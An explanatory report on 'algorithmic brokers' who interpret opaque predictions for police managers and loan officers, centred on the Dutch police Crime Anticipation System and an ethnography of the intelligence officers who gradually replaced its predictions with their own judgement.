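# Algorithmic brokers in policing and banking: the people who interpret opaque predictions for those who act on them

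## What an algorithmic broker is and why organisations want one

An algorithmic broker is a person who interprets a computer system's predictions for its end users, the people who must act on them. Suppose a police computer divides a city into small squares, estimates the chance of a burglary in each over the coming week, and colours the squares where the estimate is high. When a square near the railway station turns red, the manager who assigns the patrols has to decide whether to send a car. The system gives no reason for the colour, which may be due to a run of burglaries last month or something about the make-up of the neighbourhood. A loan officer faces the same difficulty when a bank's scoring program marks an application yellow, neither a clear yes nor a clear no. Some police forces and banks have another employee, the broker, look at the output first, work out what it might mean,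 and tell the manager or loan officer what to make of it.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) gave the job its name. It reviews research on how employers use algorithms to direct, rate and discipline workers, and identifies brokerage as one of three kinds of new work that develop around such systems. Brokers try to "communicate the logic and value of the algorithmic systems" to the different groups in an organisation, using connecting practices, which bring groups together, and buffering practices, which keep them apart.

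Buffering sounds like the opposite of a broker's job, but older research shows why it belongs there. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on the Dutch police, describes two earlier studies. Country music producers connect: they coordinate songwriters, performers and sound engineers to make a hit song. At a hospital going through a reform, low-status staff buffered. Doctors and lawyers each regarded certain new tasks as none of their business and did not want to work together, so the brokers took on the tasks and kept the two professions from having to deal with each other. A broker of predictions can do both in a morning, carrying the crime map to the police manager and sparing the manager the software. (The price of buffering is that the people who built the map may never hear what the manager thought of it.)

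The other two kinds of work in the review are curation and articulation. Curation means cleaning and sorting data, and removing what should not be there, so that managers can use it. Employers often leave this to low-paid contract workers, such as the moderators who delete offensive posts for social media companies. Articulation means making systems fit together and patching them when they fail. Uber, for example, had a program that compared a driver's daily photo with the one on file. When the program could not match a driver who had shaved off his beard, a human worker looked at the pictures and decided whether he was the same man. Unlike a broker, neither the moderator nor the photo checker explains predictions to anybody.

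In practice, one person may do several of these jobs. Kellogg and colleagues mention crime analysts who gained standing in their police department partly by cleaning and joining up the data behind the predictions they promoted. Research on the Dutch police uses the word "curator" differently, for a broker who has stopped passing on the system's predictions and replaces them with his or her own judgement.

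### Why the predictions need explaining

Computer programs have long advised people, but the earlier ones needed less explaining. To build an expert system, the usual kind in the 1990s, developers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code. A lending program of this sort might turn down anyone with two missed payments in a year, and a loan officer who doubted the rule could ask the specialist it came from. A learning algorithm derives its decision rule from data, so the loan officer has no such specialist to ask. Developers feed it the records of thousands of past loans, and it finds the combinations of facts that went with default and applies the resulting formula to the next applicant.

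The formula need not resemble anything a human would think of. Waardenburg borrows an example from the researcher Jenna Burrell. People recognise junk mail by type, such as the phishing scam, the Viagra pitch or the stranger with a fortune to move out of Nigeria. A machine-learning spam filter breaks a message into words and ignores their order. It has learned a weight for each word, with "click", "dollar" and "price" among the suspicious ones, and it flags the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The filter may well be right, but people don't make sense of a message by adding up word weights, so the sum doesn't give them the kind of reason they would give each other.

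Researchers use the term opacity for this condition, in which people cannot tell why a system gave a certain output. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that reviewed Burrell's work, reports her complaint that the debate had failed to distinguish between opacity's different sources. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, describes Burrell's three sources and adds a fourth.

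- Secrecy. A company keeps its code and data to itself. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants, its reporters had to work backwards from more than 10,000 defendants' files.
- Technical illiteracy. The code may be open to inspection, but the person looking at it has no training. "You lost me at http," one Dutch police manager told the colleague who interpreted the crime map.
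- The learning itself. The system builds its own representation of the problem without regard to whether humans can follow it. After AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its developers could not explain exactly how it had arrived at its strategies.
- Size, which is Christin's addition. Google's internet services run on more than two billion lines of code, and often nobody, programmers included, can identify the part responsible for a particular result.

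These differences matter because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training ends technical illiteracy. In practice, a trained colleague can also make up for technical illiteracy, so this is where a broker can most naturally help. Neither disclosure nor training does much about opacity that comes from machine learning itself.

Police forces and banks may not often face that last kind, since many of their models are far simpler than AlphaGo. The Dutch crime map uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose weights anyone with access can print out. Waardenburg nevertheless reports that the amount of data and the number of predictions made the system's reasoning opaque in practice, even to the data scientists who maintained it. That is closer to Christin's problem of size than to reasoning that defies human understanding, and it leaves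 more room for technical help than the comparison with AlphaGo suggests.

### What a broker has to know

People carried knowledge between groups that did not understand each other long before learning algorithms existed. Organisation researchers call these people knowledge brokers. Waardenburg uses a definition in which a knowledge broker comes from neither group and so has to learn about both.

How hard this is depends on what separates the groups. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, describes three boundaries of increasing difficulty. At a syntactic boundary, the two sides share a language, so somebody only has to transfer the information. At a semantic boundary, something new has come up and the old words no longer mean the same to everyone, so somebody has to translate. At a pragmatic boundary, the two sides also want different things, and one or both must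 give up part of what they know and do.

Carlile's *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), a companion paper, gives the example of the word "price", which departments can use with each other without trouble until conditions change and they have to ask what it means now. Its example of the pragmatic boundary is General Electric, which in the 1990s began selling jet engines at cost and making its money from servicing them. This gave maintenance staff a say in how the designers built an engine. The two groups could not settle that by agreeing on vocabulary, because the change shifted power from one to the other.

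A single red square on the map can involve all three boundaries. The manager and the data scientist both understand the square's location and the hours it covers, but they may not agree on whether "high risk" means high compared with the next street or with the same street last week. And a manager who has two cars, and has promised one of them to shopkeepers across town, faces a conflict that no explanation of the map will remove. Waardenburg, following Carlile, places the broker's work at the semantic boundary. A broker isn't needed when people already share a language, and can't resolve a clash of interests.

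Røvik (2016), in *Knowledge Transfer as Translation*, splits translation into two phases. The translator first turns a working practice into something portable, such as a description or a manual (de-contextualising), and then turns that into something people in a new place can do (contextualising). For algorithmic brokers, the first phase is working out what a prediction means in the system that made it (translating from), and the second is restating it in terms the end user can act on (translating to).

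Røvik also lists four things a translator can do with the material: copy, add, omit and alter. A broker copies by forwarding the whole crime map, adds by mentioning that a known burglar has just come out of prison, omits by leaving out the squares that look silly, and alters by moving a square to the next street.

Both halves of the work require knowledge of both sides, which Røvik calls "contextual bilingualism". Waardenburg illustrates this with the first line of Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, which English readers know as "Mother died today." Camus wrote "Aujourd'hui, maman est morte," which puts "today" first and uses a word closer to "mom". A translator who does not know how much time matters in Camus's philosophy puts the stress in the wrong place, and English readers cannot tell.

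The theory assumes that somebody understands the material being translated, which may not be true of a learning algorithm. A translator stuck on a French sentence can ask a French speaker, but when a broker can't explain a red square, the developers won't know either if the opacity comes from the learning itself. Kellogg and colleagues warned in 2020 that even brokers with a computer science background might not be able to interpret the systems fully, and called for research on what brokers do then. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, the journal version of the Dutch police study, still counted as one of the first field accounts of algorithmic brokers when it appeared. The brokers it describes ended up substituting their own judgement for the predictions.

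A broker could probably help a manager without understanding how the algorithm works, so one could object that the theory requires too much. A family doctor passes on a blood test result without knowing how the laboratory's machine works, and the patient is right to act on it because the test has a known error rate. Similarly, a broker could tell the manager how many of last year's red squares on the crime map had a burglary, which would show how far to trust the map in general. But to decide whether to look for unlocked back doors or a particular van, the patrol needs somebody with an idea of why the square is red.

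### Why organisations create the role

Managers usually appoint brokers because they have bought or built a system that people are not using. The research that Kellogg and colleagues review includes many examples, such as fashion buyers who adapted a system's recommendations to fit their own experience, and journalists and legal professionals who left scores and analytics unused in their daily work. A broker can help when people do not understand the output. But some of those journalists and legal professionals also called the tools' data and methods crude, and another explanation from a colleague will not persuade someone who understands a tool and thinks it is bad.

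Developers are badly placed to explain their own systems. They generally know too little about police work or lending, as Waardenburg notes, and end users know too little about the technology. According to TDWI's *Coming Soon to Analytics Teams* (2022), an article from a training and research organisation for data professionals, data scientists may also resent requests to simplify their results, and the gap in understanding widens as the models improve.

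The American life insurer MassMutual faced this problem in 2013, when it wanted to detect fraud faster. *Now Hiring* (Fisher, 2019) describes how the company created a role called product manager. Product managers asked each department what it needed to spot fraud, explained this to the data analysts, and then helped line managers turn the resulting numbers into specific measures. MassMutual's chief of data science credited the wider collaboration with "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue and profit. This is the company's own estimate, with no comparison to test it against, but the account of how the work ran is useful.

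Management also wants a return on its spending, and a prediction that nobody acts on earns nothing. Henke, Levine and McInerney (2018), in *Analytics translator*, are blunt about this. The three McKinsey consultants divide an analytics project into five steps, and the translator's task in the last one is to drive "adoption among business users". The pressure has not gone away. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found nearly nine in ten reporting that their organisations regularly used AI, while only 37 percent attributed any effect on operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. (The survey covers chatbots and coding agents too, so it shows the general mood more than the demand for brokers.)

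Explaining a prediction and driving adoption are different jobs, and they conflict whenever the prediction is poor. If management judges a broker by how much people use the system, the broker has little reason to tell a police manager that this week's red square is probably noise. According to Kellogg and colleagues, employers appoint brokers to persuade workers to accept outputs that often put those workers under closer control. This is a clash of interests, which Carlile calls a pragmatic boundary. Waardenburg thinks brokerage stops working at such boundaries, and if she is right, many organisations want brokers to win acceptance in situations where brokers cannot do so.

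### The forecast of two to four million translators

For a few years, this work seemed likely to become a large occupation of its own. Henke and colleagues cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, that demand for translators in the United States alone might reach two to four million by 2026. Fisher repeated the figure in *Fortune*, as did Kellogg and colleagues in their academic review. McKinsey had an interest in the subject, having just trained 1,000 translators in its own academy.

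The forecast also gave translators more to do than brokerage. A McKinsey translator first helps to choose the business problem, find the data and guide the building of the model. Turning results into recommendations and persuading people to use them comes only towards the end. The consultants considered knowledge of the industry and the company by far the most important skill, so they advised firms to train existing employees. This advice fits poorly with the theory, in which a knowledge broker comes from neither side.

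At the end of 2026, there is little sign of a profession on that scale. Fisher wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how many translators existed, because they had so many different titles. Three years later, TDWI was still announcing the role as "coming soon", and *What Analytics Translators Do (and What Skills They Need)* (Gossett, 2022) treated "analytics translator" as both a title and a skill set. The label survived in places. Slator, a language-industry news site, reported that one of McKinsey's AI surveys listed translators among 12 AI-related roles and that employers were finding them easier to hire.

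None of this strictly refutes the forecast, which was about demand rather than how many people hold the job. Tinkoff and colleagues describe employees becoming fluent with AI themselves, with or without their employers' help, which may have met some of the demand. People with other job titles, such as product manager or crime analyst, probably meet much of the rest, and nobody counts it.

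## The Dutch police: a crime prediction system and the staff chosen to interpret it

Intelligence officers in the Dutch police are among the brokers who have other job titles. They are office staff who search and analyse police data. From 2015 they also had to interpret the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), the police's own program for predicting where and when certain crimes would occur. CAS began in Amsterdam, spread to the rest of the country after a test in the winter of 2015–16, and went out of use in December 2025. Its developers changed it several times. Researchers studied it most closely between 2015 and 2019.

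### From police records to a coloured map

A learning algorithm needs many examples, so CAS dealt with crimes that happen often and that victims usually report, such as burglary, car theft and robbery. To prepare the examples, the data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres, each covering about a hectare and a half. *Predictive policing*, the Police Academy's official evaluation (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), gives this size, as does *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the Dutch government's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register. Waardenburg prints the size as "125m2", which must be a slip, because such a square would be only about 11 metres across.

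For every square, the data scientists went back three years and took a snapshot every two weeks. Waardenburg counts 76 snapshots per square, and Mali and colleagues count 78, the number of fortnights in three years. Each snapshot became one row of data, containing:

- eight technical entries, such as the date and the name of the police station;
- 19 variables about the population, such as the number of one-parent households, the average house price and the average age;
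- 28 variables about the crime in question, such as the time since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks;
- the outcome, which was whether that crime happened in the square during the next two weeks.

A row for a hypothetical square might show 140 addresses, two burglaries in the past fortnight, nine days since the last burglary, and an outcome of "yes" because another burglary followed. The Amsterdam police region had 9,918 inhabited squares, which gives about 750,000 such rows for that region alone.

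The data scientists then used logistic regression to find how the 47 population and crime variables together related to this yes-or-no outcome. The resulting formula gave every square a probability for the coming period. (Mali and colleagues also describe a neural network, which would be much harder to read. Waardenburg, who went through the algorithm with one of the data scientists, mentions only logistic regression, and so does the register.)

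Because a patrol cannot watch a whole city, the map in the version that Mali and colleagues evaluated coloured only the 3 percent of squares with the highest scores, with red for the highest and orange and yellow for the rest. A red square ranked among the riskiest in the area, but a burglary there was not necessarily likely. A quiet week produced as many coloured squares as a bad one because the percentage was fixed. The system drew a separate map for each of the week's 21 eight-hour blocks. By the time Waardenburg watched people use it, the blocks were four hours long, and every week the system automatically collected new data, rebuilt the model and drew new maps.

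Mali and colleagues checked the accuracy of 98 fortnightly burglary forecasts for the Amsterdam region, up to September 2015. On average, 13.5 percent of burglaries fell inside a coloured square, 4.5 times as many as would be expected from picking 3 percent of the squares at random. Another 17.1 percent happened right next to a coloured square. The total was about 31 percent, compared with the 40 percent or so that the developers had claimed.

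Random picking is easy to beat, though. Burglars often strike again near a recent break-in, so an officer with a list of last month's addresses would probably beat it too. The list is a fair comparison because Mali and colleagues found that crime history largely determined the predictions in the national test, and the other variables hardly mattered. This was partly because the national version of CAS had only about a third of the variables available in Amsterdam. A red square probably meant, more often than not, that burglars had been there recently, but the people who received the maps could not see which variables had influenced the predictions.

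CAS also had no record of where the police had been. If a patrol scared off a burglar in a red square, the data showed a high score and no burglary, and the model adjusted as if its prediction had been wrong. Mali and colleagues expected this to make the predictions steadily worse. An intelligence officer who knew about the patrol could in principle allow for it, which is a good reason to have someone check the map before it goes to a manager.

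### Why the police built their own system

The Amsterdam police had tried prediction before CAS. An early warning system from 2005 forecast trends, and a later monitor added a forecast line to graphs of the police's results. Neither was much use on the street because the findings were too general to turn into assignments, whereas CAS gave patrols a place and a time.

According to Waardenburg, the police could have bought PredPol, an American program that had inspired the Dutch data scientists. National management preferred to build a system so that the police could avoid sharing sensitive data with an outside company and choose the variables themselves. But Mali and colleagues write that no other system was available when the work began. They agree that not having to share the data was an advantage, and they list others that counted when the police chose CAS for the national test: the police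 knew the algorithm and could share it, did not depend on a supplier, and had no large bill to pay.

Because the police controlled the variables, they could leave out data on individuals, which they did to prevent profiling. CAS scored places and never named a likely burglar, but residents still affected the scores through figures such as household type and house prices. The Algorithm Register describes a version from the system's last years that also counted how many known suspects of a given crime lived near each square. Nobody could trace that count to a person, but it depended on whom the police had suspected in the past.

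### A disappointing test and a new task

Waardenburg reports that the data scientists tried CAS for several months in 2015 in five large cities, and that the test "was considered a success". The official evaluation differs from this account. Mali and colleagues followed four police teams from mid-October 2015 to 1 February 2016, in Enschede, the north of Groningen, Hoefkade (a dense part of The Hague) and Hoorn (a small town with a large rural district). Amsterdam, where CAS was already running, may be the fifth city.

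The test's planners assumed that burglary would fall further, or rise less, in these areas than elsewhere. Mali and colleagues compared each month from September to February with the same month a year earlier. Burglaries fell by an average of 8.9 percent in Enschede, 7.8 percent in Groningen and 5.2 percent in Hoorn, and rose by 8.6 percent in Hoefkade. They fell by 13.9 percent in the Netherlands as a whole, so all four areas did worse than the country.

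This does not prove that CAS was useless. The four areas had only about 750 burglaries between them during the test, too few to reveal a modest effect, and Mali and colleagues say their design could not prove an effect either way. The teams also did little with the maps. Hoefkade was short of staff and never assigned more than two officers to the predictions, and often assigned none. Groningen made the most serious attempt and devoted whole shifts to the predictions, but it did not move enough staff to the evenings, when the risk was highest. Its burglary figures still lagged behind the national trend.

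The "success" probably comes from the mood of the people involved. Managers, information staff and patrol officers told the evaluators that they wanted to go on, although in the survey of the teams only 34 percent were keen to continue, 21 percent wanted nothing more to do with it, and most of the rest had no strong opinion. Mali and colleagues shared the enthusiasm, and asked how the police should introduce predictive policing, not whether they should. They thought it had potential that the police were wasting when they turned the maps into work on the street.

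Their remedy was to have somebody enrich the predictions before a manager used them, in three steps:

- Actualising means correcting the prediction for recent local news. If the police arrest a prolific burglar on Monday, the risk in that burglar's neighbourhood is lower than the map shows.
- Interpreting means adding context, such as how burglars have been getting in lately and which known offenders work that way.
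- Explaining means finding out why this place has a high risk at this time.

An employee with access to police records can do the first two. Explaining is a research question, and hardly anybody attempted it during the test. The local information staff mostly listed the addresses, times, methods and loot of earlier burglaries in the coloured squares. Mali and colleagues noticed that the staff did this largely to check whether the prediction was right, and that the lists gave a manager no advice beyond where to patrol. The Hoorn team asked its neighbourhood officers what they knew, but this took so long that the team could do it only for forecasts six weeks ahead.

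In Waardenburg's account, the importance of the intelligence officers became clear during the test and surprised the evaluators. The plan for the test already called for the regional information departments to turn CAS predictions into advice on deployment, but the test provided evidence of how much depended on the people doing this work.

### Back-office staff between two groups who rarely met

The intelligence officers were an unlikely choice for such a demanding task. Before CAS, they had mainly looked up crime numbers, suspects or criminal networks in police databases for colleagues without direct access. The work required little education and no knowledge of technology or policing, and others in the police regarded it as low-status. One of the officers told Waardenburg that it suited people who "wanted to join the police without wanting to work on the street".

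The staff chosen to interpret the system had the advantage of knowing the databases. They also came from neither of the groups they were to connect, as the theory expects of a knowledge broker, but at first they knew little about either group.

Mali and colleagues had warned that the police could not assume information staff would understand what predictive policing meant for their work, let alone invent new routines for it. The staff's analytical tools were modest, and few seemed to want better ones. They often needed permission to do extra work, and their superiors did not always appreciate it. The evaluators recommended giving the staff a stronger position and the skills for explanatory analysis.

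The data scientists thought the officers needed less preparation. They believed the officers could simply receive the maps and do the job with access to the police databases, without knowing the model's parameters or other technical details. But the lead developer, whom Waardenburg calls Dennis, also wanted them to study the maps and work out what caused the risk, so that the police could remove the cause and not just fight the symptoms.

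This division of labour has some merit, because the cause of a burglary is different from the reason a square is red. No variable in CAS records whether a street has bad locks, so an officer who memorised all 47 weights still wouldn't know. Somebody has to ask the neighbourhood officer or read the old reports.

But the officer also has to know why a square is red to decide where to start. If it is red because of three burglaries last week, the officer can look at those cases, but if it is red because of its housing and population, the officer has to do something else, or perhaps doubt the prediction. The team in Hoorn wanted to know about the variables before it began, and Mali and colleagues concluded that not knowing which ones mattered made people less willing to accept the predictions and less able to think of a response. An official report had therefore warned the police about the missing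 explanations that later led the intelligence officers to replace predictions with their own judgement.

The way the work was organised made it hard for the data scientists and the police to close that gap by talking. The data science team, which grew from three people in 2012 to about 20 in 2017, worked in a different building, far from daily police operations. Most of its members also had other projects, such as image recognition for investigating child sexual abuse. They were only occasionally in contact with the intelligence officers, by email or at meetings held about twice a year, and they rarely spoke with police managers. This did not trouble them, because they believed that machine learning produced a different kind of knowledge from police experience, and that they could and should produce it at a distance from police work.

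The police managers had little wish for closer contact either. They saw their job as deciding what the police should do, found CAS foreign and extremely complicated, and left anything involving data to the intelligence officers. So a question about a red square could reach a data scientist only through an intelligence officer, who might wait months for the next meeting.

### How Waardenburg studied the officers

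Waardenburg did the fieldwork herself and analysed it with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, her co-authors on *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. She followed the intelligence department of one police station in a large Dutch city from October 2016 to April 2019. The department had about 15 full-time employees, and she spent 565 hours observing their work, about three days a week in the second year. She usually sat at the desk next to an officer's and wrote down which parts of CAS the officer used, how the officer tried to make sense of a prediction and what the managers heard about it.

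She also attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, but only two meetings with data scientists, because these were rare. She conducted 33 formal interviews, with 13 police managers, eight intelligence officers, seven data scientists and five patrol officers.

Ethnographies like this one are good at showing how a job changes. A survey in 2019 might have shown that intelligence officers distrusted CAS, but not that they had at first passed on its predictions in full, or what made them stop. Waardenburg watched much of that change as it happened, but CAS was already in use when she arrived, so her account of its development and introduction relies on documents and people's memories. In April 2019, for example, she asked the two longest-serving officers to reconstruct how their work had changed since 2015.

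She also became part of the department. The officers let her run database searches, and she eventually taught newcomers to use CAS. This gave her knowledge that an interviewer would not get, but some of the people she studied learned the system from her.

Waardenburg studied a single station, so her study cannot show how common its practices were. The four test teams already differed a good deal. In three of them the information worker sat with the local police, but in Hoefkade they sat elsewhere, which matters if much of what an officer knows comes from corridor talk. Waardenburg partly made up for studying only one station by attending regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, where people from other stations described the same struggles and, near the end, the same need to replace predictions. People who attend such gatherings may be more engaged than their colleagues,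 so their accounts suggest that her station was not an extreme exception, but do not show that it was typical. The study was also not designed to test whether the officers' judgement was any better than the map's predictions, which would require comparing both with the crimes that followed.

### Criticism and the end of CAS

CAS had critics from early on. In 2015 the Dutch civil rights group Bits of Freedom gave the police its Big Brother Award over predictive policing. Amnesty International later warned that CAS could absorb and amplify society's prejudices. It also objected that nobody could tell how the system reached its predictions or what it contributed to safety. It considered the linking of so much data unlawful mass surveillance.

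In 2022, members of the Dutch lower house asked the government about CAS after the Netherlands Court of Audit had examined several government algorithms and the press had reported possible bias in the system. In the published reply, Tweede Kamer (2022), the government's main defence was that the crime history in CAS came mostly from citizens' reports, which the police do not control, and that this limited the system's ability to reinforce the police's own bias. That is a reasonable argument for burglary, which victims report wherever they live. It is weaker for drug dealing, which the reply lists among the crimes CAS covered, because the police mostly learn about drug deals by looking for them.

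The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics after 2022. By the end, according to the register, CAS calculated only how many incidents of a crime had occurred in or around each square over 12 weeks and how many known suspects of that crime lived nearby. This version replaced the 47-variable system that had puzzled Waardenburg's intelligence officers, and its inputs were simple enough for anyone to explain to a police manager in a sentence.

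The police began phasing CAS out on 1 December 2025, but the public heard little about it until the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that they had quietly dropped it. The justice minister explained the decision to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026). The police had started to test their algorithms against stricter legal, technical and ethical standards, CAS no longer met them, and repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The minister maintained that CAS had helped several teams but conceded that its exact operational value was unclear. CAS had been in use for ten years by then, and the evaluators had found much the same in the first winter.

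When asked how often the police had approached citizens purely because of a risk score, the minister answered that a deployment always required additional, current information and a human judgement. On paper, providing these remained the intelligence officers' job until the end, since the register describes information staff combining CAS results with other police data to produce a recommendation. In the 2015–16 test, however, the information staff's lists added little to the map, and most of the resulting assignments were for extra patrols at the places and times marked on it.

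## The Dutch police: how intelligence officers came to replace the predictions

At the station where Waardenburg did her fieldwork, the intelligence officers began by passing on lists of predictions, as the information staff had done in the test of 2015–16. By the spring of 2019, the advice they gave police managers relied little on CAS, and the managers did not know this. Waardenburg describes the change as a sequence of three roles. As messengers, the officers passed on every prediction. As interpreters, they selected predictions and added information to them. As curators, they replaced the predictions with their own judgement, which she calls substitution. She gives no exact dates for the roles. They overlapped because the officers kept using what they had learned in one role in the next.

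### Messengers

The police managers never really looked at the crime map. They wanted a weekly overview to plan shifts with, and producing one was tedious. An intelligence officer chose a type of crime and clicked through a menu of time blocks. A week has 42 blocks of four hours, and CAS covered four types of crime at each station, so the overview took 168 selections. Each time a coloured square appeared, the officer typed a line into a Word document with the crime, the day, the hours and the neighbourhood. Wendy, one of the officers (all names are pseudonyms), remembered that doing it well took a day or two at first.

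For each type of crime, CAS predicted on average one time block and one or two areas a day. For four types of crime over a week, this adds up to about 28 time blocks and as many as 56 locations, far more than a manager with a few patrol cars can use.

The officers knew too little about the managers' work to choose between the predictions, and they were afraid of leaving out one that might come true, so they listed them all. Eva, another officer, told a management meeting that she had struggled to interpret the predictions and had decided to take CAS "at face value". She also thought the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions, but they did not.

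The managers did not welcome the lists. One of them, Rudy, said of predictions that were too broad that "we are quick to ignore them". Dennis, the lead developer, agreed that a list was not enough, and gave Waardenburg an example of what the officers should add. If an area had a drug problem, an officer might suggest that addicts were behind the predicted burglaries. The officer might then reason that addicts seldom prepare well, so perhaps the houses there had bad locks that anyone could open with a simple trick. Each step in this reasoning is a guess, and none of it depends on what CAS had calculated, so Dennis was in effect asking the officers to add a plausible story to each prediction.

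### Interpreters in search of reasons

The officers took the criticism seriously and tried to learn more about CAS and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show how each prediction was made. The head of the data science team answered that the algorithm "did not easily display why something was predicted". The data scientists did explain their basic methods and emailed a link to the list of variables and the name of the database the figures came from.

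This did not answer the officers' questions. Tom wanted to know whether last week's crimes counted for more than those of a year ago when CAS calculated the risky hours. Maya knew that only a few of the many variables made any particular square turn red, and wanted to know which. Wendy would have settled for the top three. A list of 47 variables is the same for every square, so it couldn't tell them why this one was red and the next one was not. (Whether anyone could have calculated such a top three is a separate question.)

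Without knowing the reason behind a prediction, Fred had to guess whether to recommend sending a patrol or telling residents to improve their locks.

### What time did the burglary happen?

Since the data scientists could not or would not tell them more, the officers searched the police databases themselves for reasons behind the predictions. Their best-documented discovery came from asking why CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning.

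People who come home to a broken window know when they left and when they returned, but not when the burglar came. The police report therefore gives a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers inferred from the reports that CAS counted each burglary at the start of this period, 08:00 in this example. They appear to have been right, since the data scientists defended the method and did not deny using it.

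A made-up example with two burglaries shows how much the choice matters. The residents of one house were away from 08:00 to 18:00, and those of another from 11:30 to 16:30. Counting at the start puts both burglaries in the morning block. Spreading each burglary evenly over the hours when it could have happened divides it among three blocks. The first adds 0.4 to the morning block, 0.4 to the early afternoon and 0.2 to the block after that, because four, four and two of its ten hours fall in those blocks. The second adds 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

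| Time block | Burglaries counted at the start | Burglaries spread over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 0 | 0.3 |

A manager using the middle column sends a car in the morning, while one using the right-hand column sends it after lunch. Because many people leave for work at about the same time, the middle column's method will cluster burglaries in the morning, regardless of when they happen.

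Spreading is not obviously correct either, because it assumes that a burglar is equally likely to come at any hour of the period. The police could have tested both methods on burglaries with a known time, such as those that set off an alarm, but Waardenburg reports no such test. When the officers suggested a different calculation, Dennis and a colleague replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

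In another unsuccessful correction, an officer emailed the data scientists to say that CAS was predicting car break-ins in places where cars were not allowed. Dennis replied that the location really was a parking area. He may have been right, but by then the officers had begun to think that the data scientists did not understand police work and were not interested in learning about it.

### Five time blocks and two locations

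The officers had more success with their colleagues. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked them what they made of a particular square. They asked what kind of locks the houses had, who lived there, where people parked and whether the street lighting was any good. Louisa emailed a neighbourhood's police officers questions about a predicted location and gave them until Friday to answer. The managers were offered several versions of the weekly document and asked for as little information as possible.

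So the officers cut the predictions from about 28 time blocks to five, and from about 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as a burglary prediction when there had been no burglaries the week before. This may have removed much of the noise, because burglars often return to places they know. But it also meant that the map could never show managers anything new, which was supposed to be the advantage of a prediction over a list of recent crimes.

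Some choices had nothing to do with the risk of crime. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes how Louisa had to choose between four burglary locations in November 2017. CAS predicted two of them all the time and had never predicted the other two before. She and her colleague Ben picked the new ones, because they thought the patrol officers would get bored with the same places and would take some variety more seriously. Ben may well have been right about the officers, but a location that CAS predicted week after week probably had many burglaries, and the patrols would now spend less time there.

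The officers annotated the predictions they kept with whatever they could find out about the place, such as "mainly student houses", "outdated locks" or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts. Ben described this as telling the managers that "It is like this for these reasons". CAS had no data on locks, however, so locks could not be the reason a square was red. The information might still help a patrol, but a manager reading the document could not tell that it came from an officer's search and that nobody knew why CAS had picked the square.

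### Adding suspects to a system without individuals

The police had kept individuals out of CAS, but Rudy told the officers that if they "dared to add suspects", the predictions would mean more to the managers. The officers did so. When CAS predicted the same place for weeks, Joey checked whether one suspect had been active there throughout, and added the suspect's name, picture and sometimes their usual method. The officers also used DNA matches, descriptions from burglary reports and photos that residents had sent through neighbourhood WhatsApp groups.

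It is normal for police officers to look out for a known burglar, and a DNA match is a good reason to do so whatever the map shows. The problem arises when the only link is a past offence near a coloured square. Suppose that a square has a one-in-ten chance of a burglary in the coming week, and that if one happens, there is a one-in-five chance that a certain local man did it. The chance that he will commit a burglary there is then 2 percent, but a slide showing a red square and his photograph makes it look much higher.

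In June 2018 Waardenburg and colleagues observed a briefing that used such a slide. CAS had predicted public nuisance, and Louisa had searched the databases for a suspect who seemed to fit and added him to the slide. Several police officers objected. They knew the man as a much tougher criminal and thought it ridiculous to watch him for mere nuisance. They gave way to the link Louisa had made at her desk after the commander said that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link".

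Patrol officers could easily take such a name for part of the prediction, and much of what they took for data was an intelligence officer's judgement. They saw one tidy slide, and many of them were in awe of the algorithm. One, who had heard how many variables it used, said "that machine must really be a monster!" Another considered the judgement of the neighbourhood's own police officer subjective and thought the data might point to something else entirely.

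The additions could also affect later CAS predictions, because the system's variables, according to Waardenburg and colleagues, included the number of suspects living in an area. If a patrol goes looking for a man and finds grounds to suspect him of something new, the squares around his home may score higher next time. Yet an inspector who checked CAS for profiling would have found no individuals in it. At this station, the additional information and human judgement that the justice minister later cited in defence of CAS introduced the focus on individuals.

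### The award for fewer burglaries

While the officers were learning to select and enrich predictions, crime in the station's area fell. The station won a national award, the "Harm Alarm", for the largest reduction in burglaries in the country, 47 percent in one year. In internal messages, the managers gave most of the credit to the learning algorithm.

The award shows that burglaries fell a lot, but not that CAS contributed to the fall. More than 90 other stations were also using CAS by the end of 2017. If the algorithm caused the fall, burglaries should have fallen more at stations that used it than at those that did not, but nobody at the station made that comparison. Waardenburg mentions another possible cause, that criminals were giving up burglary, which is hard work, for cybercrime.

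An award for the largest fall also picks out an extreme case. Suppose that burglaries were independent of each other and that each of the country's 168 stations averaged 200 a year, with no change in that rate. By chance alone, the largest fall at any station from one year to the next would still typically be nearly a quarter. If burglary also dropped everywhere by 13.9 percent, as it did during the test winter of 2015–16, the largest fall would typically be about a third. Real burglaries come in series, because one active burglar can commit dozens, and this makes the swings larger still. A fall of 47 percent could therefore happen even if the algorithm had no effect.

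Even if the police deserved the credit, it would be hard to say which of them had earned it. By this time the intelligence officers were discarding most of the predictions and adding their own information to the rest. The award could just as well have gone to these officers for their judgement, or to the patrols, who now had to report at the end of a shift that they had visited the predicted places.

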